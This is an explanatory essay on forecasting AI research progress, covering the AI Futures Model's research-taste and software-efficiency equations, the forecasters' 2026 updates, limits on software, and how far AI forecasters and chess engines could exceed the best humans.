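The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, released its AI Futures Model in December 2025. In this model, AI systems first take over all the coding at a leading AI company, then match and later surpass the research taste of the company's best researcher.

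Faster coding allows more experiments until computing power runs short, while better taste makes each experiment more valuable. The model multiplies the two:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput.

Software efficiency S then grows according to a version of the economist Jones's equation:

growth rate of S = research effort × S^(−β),

where β again sets how quickly progress gets harder.

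The company's median researcher has a taste of 1. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations higher, has a taste of 3.7, so the experiments they choose are worth 3.7 times as much. The model assumes that every standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor, about 1.5.

AI systems are on the same scale. Each tenfold increase in effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by software efficiency, moves an AI system up by a fixed number of standard deviations. Returns measured in standard deviations are therefore logarithmic, like Elo ratings in chess. But each standard deviation multiplies the value of an experiment, so that value grows as a power of effective compute. Felten's readers argued about which scale to use, and the model uses a unit that matters to research. Its conversion to that unit may not be right, however, and many of its numbers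 are presented as intuitive guesses.

### Nine standard deviations

In an online discussion of the model, one reader doubted that its conversion from standard deviations to taste holds far beyond the human range. If three standard deviations multiply taste by 3.7, nine should multiply it by 3.7³, or about 50. The reader did not know whether someone nine standard deviations above the median could find research ideas 50 times better.

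In the model, a superintelligent AI researcher is one whose lead over the company's best human is twice that human's lead over the median. The best human is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, which puts the AI at 9.3. Its taste is about 50 times the median and 14 times the best human's.

One of the model's authors replied that the reader's summary had left out the limits on taste, which make taste grow more slowly at high levels than the formula suggests. The author thought the formula was a good approximation around the human range and cited a survey with 12 responses. In the survey, each standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top was worth about as much as the average one between the median and the top. The ratio was 1.01 if "top" meant the best of a thousand researchers and 0.95 if it meant the best of a hundred. The author warned against relying heavily on such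 a small survey.

Even a large survey couldn't settle how far AI researchers could surpass humans, because the dispute is entirely about taste beyond the best human's, which the survey doesn't cover. In a normal distribution, only about one person in 10¹⁹ is nine standard deviations above average, so nobody has ever met such a researcher. Suppose taste follows the model's curve up to the best human and then levels off at ten times the median. The twelve survey answers would fit this curve equally well, but no AI researcher could be more than 2.7 times as good as the best human.

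The reader also questioned why the model uses the average taste of all the researchers whom AI has not yet replaced, since the best few probably contribute more than their share by setting the direction for everyone else. The author agreed that a different kind of average might be better. If the best people already steer the whole company, replacing the other researchers with AI systems whose taste is as good as the best people's would add less than the model predicts.

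Another commenter doubted that research taste is a general ability. On this view, researchers acquire it by seeing how experiments turn out, and it becomes less useful as the field moves on to unfamiliar problems. An AI system could learn once from every textbook and expert interview, but would then need new experiments to keep its taste up to date. Its advantage over people would depend on its intelligence, how much it learned from each experiment, and how many experiments it could run.

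### When better taste is enough

The model can show whether improvements in taste alone would keep research accelerating if coding and computing power stayed fixed. Let m be the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. Taste then rises in proportion to S^m, where S is software efficiency, while the growing difficulty of research divides progress by S^β. The growth rate of software efficiency is therefore proportional to S^(m − β), so progress accelerates if m is greater than β and slows down if m is less. The ratio m/β plays the same role as r, the returns to research effort.

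The December model's central values were m = 0.248 and β = 0.315, a ratio of 0.79. With these values, each doubling of research speed takes about a fifth longer than the one before. But the authors were very unsure of the values, and in 38% of their simulations each doubling took less time than the one before.

The value of m depends on how much better the best researchers are than the median and on how quickly AI taste improves. The estimate of that rate is based on how quickly AI systems passed through the human range on various measures. Those records show how long AI takes to go from the level of an ordinary performer to that of the best, but not how far it could go beyond that, which is also the main gap in the evidence from chess.

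In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They made only minor changes to their assumptions about what would follow. The new evidence was mostly about programming, so it had little bearing on how far research taste could improve.

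In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave new estimates for taste. Lifland had raised his after seeing results from a forthcoming test by P-Zero Research. In the table, the slope is how quickly AI taste improves in the model. The last two columns are rough calculations from the other figures, with β and everything else kept at the December values.

| Estimate | Slope | Best human's taste (median = 1) | Taste at nine standard deviations | Each doubling of research speed takes |
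|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before August | 2.1 | 3.7 | 51 | 21% longer |
| Lifland, August | 2.3 | 4 | 64 | 7% longer |
| Halstead, August | 2.69 | 4.35 | 82 | 8% less time |
| Kokotajlo, August | 3 | 4 | 64 | 11% less time |

The highest of the three forecasters' estimates of the best human's taste is only 18% above the lowest, but at nine standard deviations the gap is more than 60%. The forecasters work together and broadly agree about human researchers, but some of their estimates imply a slowdown and others a speedup.

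Lifland and colleagues also added to the model the time a company needs to train a new system with its improved methods. This made very fast progress less likely, but training time only limits how often researchers can improve and doesn't affect how good they can eventually become.

Other forecasters leave out superhuman taste, which amounts to assuming that AI cannot surpass the best human researchers. METR, which measures the capabilities of AI systems, does this in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), though it chose the assumption for simplicity and does not claim that it is true. METR warns that progress could be faster than the model predicts if superhuman taste made AI development orders of magnitude more efficient. The model also assumes that AI will approach full automation of research without reaching it.

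### Limits on software

A forecaster can instead put the ceiling on what researchers are trying to improve. Davidson and Houlden do this in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, the Forethought paper that gave r a median of 1.2. They assume that the efficiency of AI software has a limit far above that of the first systems able to automate AI research. On that assumption, AI research is bounded, as a game is, but researchers can still improve the software a great deal before reaching the limit.

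They also measure gains as a number of parallel researchers instead of as research taste. To estimate that number, they start from how quickly the computing power AI systems need for the same performance has fallen, then add an allowance for better performance. The AI Futures team considers this unit less natural than taste. It makes the gains comparable with data on human research, but using it requires knowing how many more researchers would match a given improvement in researcher quality, which is unknown.

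How much the limit matters depends on r. Suppose that doubling research effort doubles the speed of progress, and that the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month. If r is 1.2, each later doubling takes about 11% less time than the one before, and a thousandfold improvement takes about 6.3 months. Raising the limit from a thousandfold to a millionfold allows much more progress but adds only about two months to the time needed to reach it.

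If r is 0.4, the bottom of Forethought's range, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last, and a thousandfold improvement takes about 1,500 years. Diminishing returns would then effectively stop progress long before it reached either limit, so whether software has a ceiling would make no practical difference.

Nobody can measure the distance to the limit directly. Andy Jones could compare his Hex programs with one that plays perfectly, but there is no perfect AI training method to compare today's methods with. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, an earlier forecast, capped algorithmic performance at a multiple of its 2023 level, with growth falling to zero as software approached the cap. The default range for the cap came from an internal poll. The AI Futures Model has limits too, but its authors found that they usually make little difference to how soon superintelligence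 arrives after full automation, because the limits are so high.

### Room above the best forecasters

A perfect score at predicting world events requires assigning 100% to everything that happens and 0% to everything that doesn't. Some events depend on chance, so even an ideal forecaster can't reach that score. How far a forecaster could surpass humans therefore depends on the gap between the best people's scores and the highest achievable score.

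Daniel Reeves thinks human forecasters may already be close to the best possible accuracy. He co-authored a 2010 study that compared prediction markets, where people bet on future events, with simple statistical models. The markets' typical error was only 3% smaller than the models' for American football and 6% smaller for film revenues. Reeves suggests that most of the remaining error may be impossible for any forecaster to remove.

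In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), Scott Alexander argues that these percentages make the gains look too small. One football model's only input was which team was playing at home. Adding the teams' win-loss records improved the predictions by 0.8 percentage points, and switching to a prediction market improved them by another 0.4, half as much as the gain from knowing which teams were playing and how good they were. Alexander adds that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues use salary caps and similar rules to keep teams evenly matched.

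To address that objection, Reeves and his co-authors repeated the football comparison using only games between a winning team and a losing one. The market's typical error was 13.0 points, against 13.5 for the model based on wins and losses, so the market's advantage stayed small even when the teams were unequal. This is strong evidence about football, where results depend heavily on luck.

World politics seems to leave more room for skill than sport does. Alexander compares the two using the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always guessing 50% scores 0.25. The sports markets improved on guessing by 0.04, while professional forecasters on the website Metaculus, who mostly answered questions about world politics, improved on it by 0.13, to about 0.12.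 That rules out a limit as tight as the one in sport, but it doesn't show how much of the remaining 0.12 is due to chance.

Alexander estimates the highest achievable score by analogy. His scale gives an average person 0, professional forecasters 35 and a perfect forecaster about 100. He puts the best human team, Samotsvety, at 40 to 50. The last column of the table shows how far, on average, an AI forecaster with each score would move a prediction market from 50% towards the right answer.

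| Assumption about the best possible AI | Highest score | Market estimate |
|---|---|---|
| It improves on the best people as much as markets improved on simple models | 56 | 54% |
| It improves on Samotsvety as much as Samotsvety improved on earlier professionals | 65 | 56% |
| It is as far above the best people as ideal chess play is | 85 | 62% |

Alexander offers the figures as rough guesses, and they depend heavily on Samotsvety's score. He gets 65 by adding the team's 15-point lead over professionals to its score of 50. That score is based on the team's own published record, and one reviewer of the essay suggested 40 for messier conditions. A score of 40 would reduce the lead to 5 points and the estimate to 45, which is below the 50 he started from.

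He doesn't expect a huge improvement, but he thinks even four points would be useful, because people consult markets to decide between probabilities such as 55% and 75%. He also thinks that a forecaster this good would be better at designing policies and at noticing dangers nobody had thought to ask about. The scoring scale doesn't count those benefits because it measures performance on a fixed objective, while choosing which questions to ask is closer to open-ended research.

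### From pawns to forecasting scores

For his chess estimate, Alexander writes that programs could at first beat the best humans only in even games but can now give them a handicap worth 2.4 pawns. He sees no clear sign of a plateau and rounds the handicap up to three pawns, which he equates with three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. He then adds three times the gap between professional forecasters and Samotsvety to get 85.

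The estimated maximum varies widely depending on where Samotsvety is placed. If Samotsvety is at 50, adding three times the 15-point gap gives a maximum of 95. If Samotsvety is at 40, the gap is 5 points and the maximum is 55. Alexander's figure lies between these two estimates.

Programs have since given much larger handicaps. By Kaufman's count, Leela's blitz wins over Nakamura at knight and rook odds were worth about 3 and 4 pawns, and its drawn bullet match at queen odds was worth 8. If three pawns raise a forecasting score from 50 to 85 and each extra pawn adds the same number of points, four pawns raise it to 97 and eight to 143, far above a perfect score. So pawns can't be converted into forecasting points at a fixed rate, at least over this range.

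Humans need a smaller handicap against engines in slower games. Kaufman estimates that in classical chess the very best players should beat Leela at knight odds, so Alexander's 2.4 pawns is about right for people who have time to think. Forecasters usually have days or weeks, so slow games are the better comparison.

Claude Fable, an AI model that Alexander consulted, estimated that ideal play would level off at a handicap of three to five pawns against grandmasters and that no program could ever win without its queen. Alexander couldn't follow its reasoning. Leela already wins many fast online games at queen odds, though mostly against players well below the top, so the claim about the queen could hold only for strong opponents with plenty of time.

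Some of Alexander's early readers objected that chess suits AI unusually well, since a program can play itself millions of times. He answered that he was using chess only to estimate how far the best people are from ideal performance, not how hard it is to build a better forecaster. That answers their objection, but people could be far from ideal at chess and close to it at forecasting. Larger handicaps also weaken the comparison, because Leela wins those games partly by provoking mistakes, and a forecaster has no opponent to trap.

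### Testing the estimates

Forecasting may provide an answer soon. Alexander expects that within a year or two AI forecasters will either level off near the best humans or go well past them, and he gives the second outcome about a 70% chance. If they go well past the best humans, Reeves's view will be wrong for forecasting questions. If they level off, the cause could be irreducible chance, or it could be a flaw in their training, as it was for the Oware programs that stopped improving well below the ceiling.

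Research taste is harder to test. According to Lifland and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in preliminary P-Zero results on research tasks whose outcomes can be checked, but it did little better than chance at predicting experts' preferences between safety proposals. Even if the P-Zero result holds up, it shows when AI reaches the top of the human range but does not test the curve above it.

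Above the human range, standard deviations have no independent meaning because there are no people to count, but the AI Futures Model still makes testable predictions. With the December values, each tenfold increase in effective compute should make an AI system's chosen experiments about 1.8 times as valuable, and getting from the best human's taste to 50 times the median should take roughly a 40,000-fold increase. Researchers could test this by giving successive AI systems the same budget for experiments and measuring how much each one's choices improved the software. If the gains shrank well before the predicted level, and the researchers had ruled out a problem with training, the model would have too much headroom.
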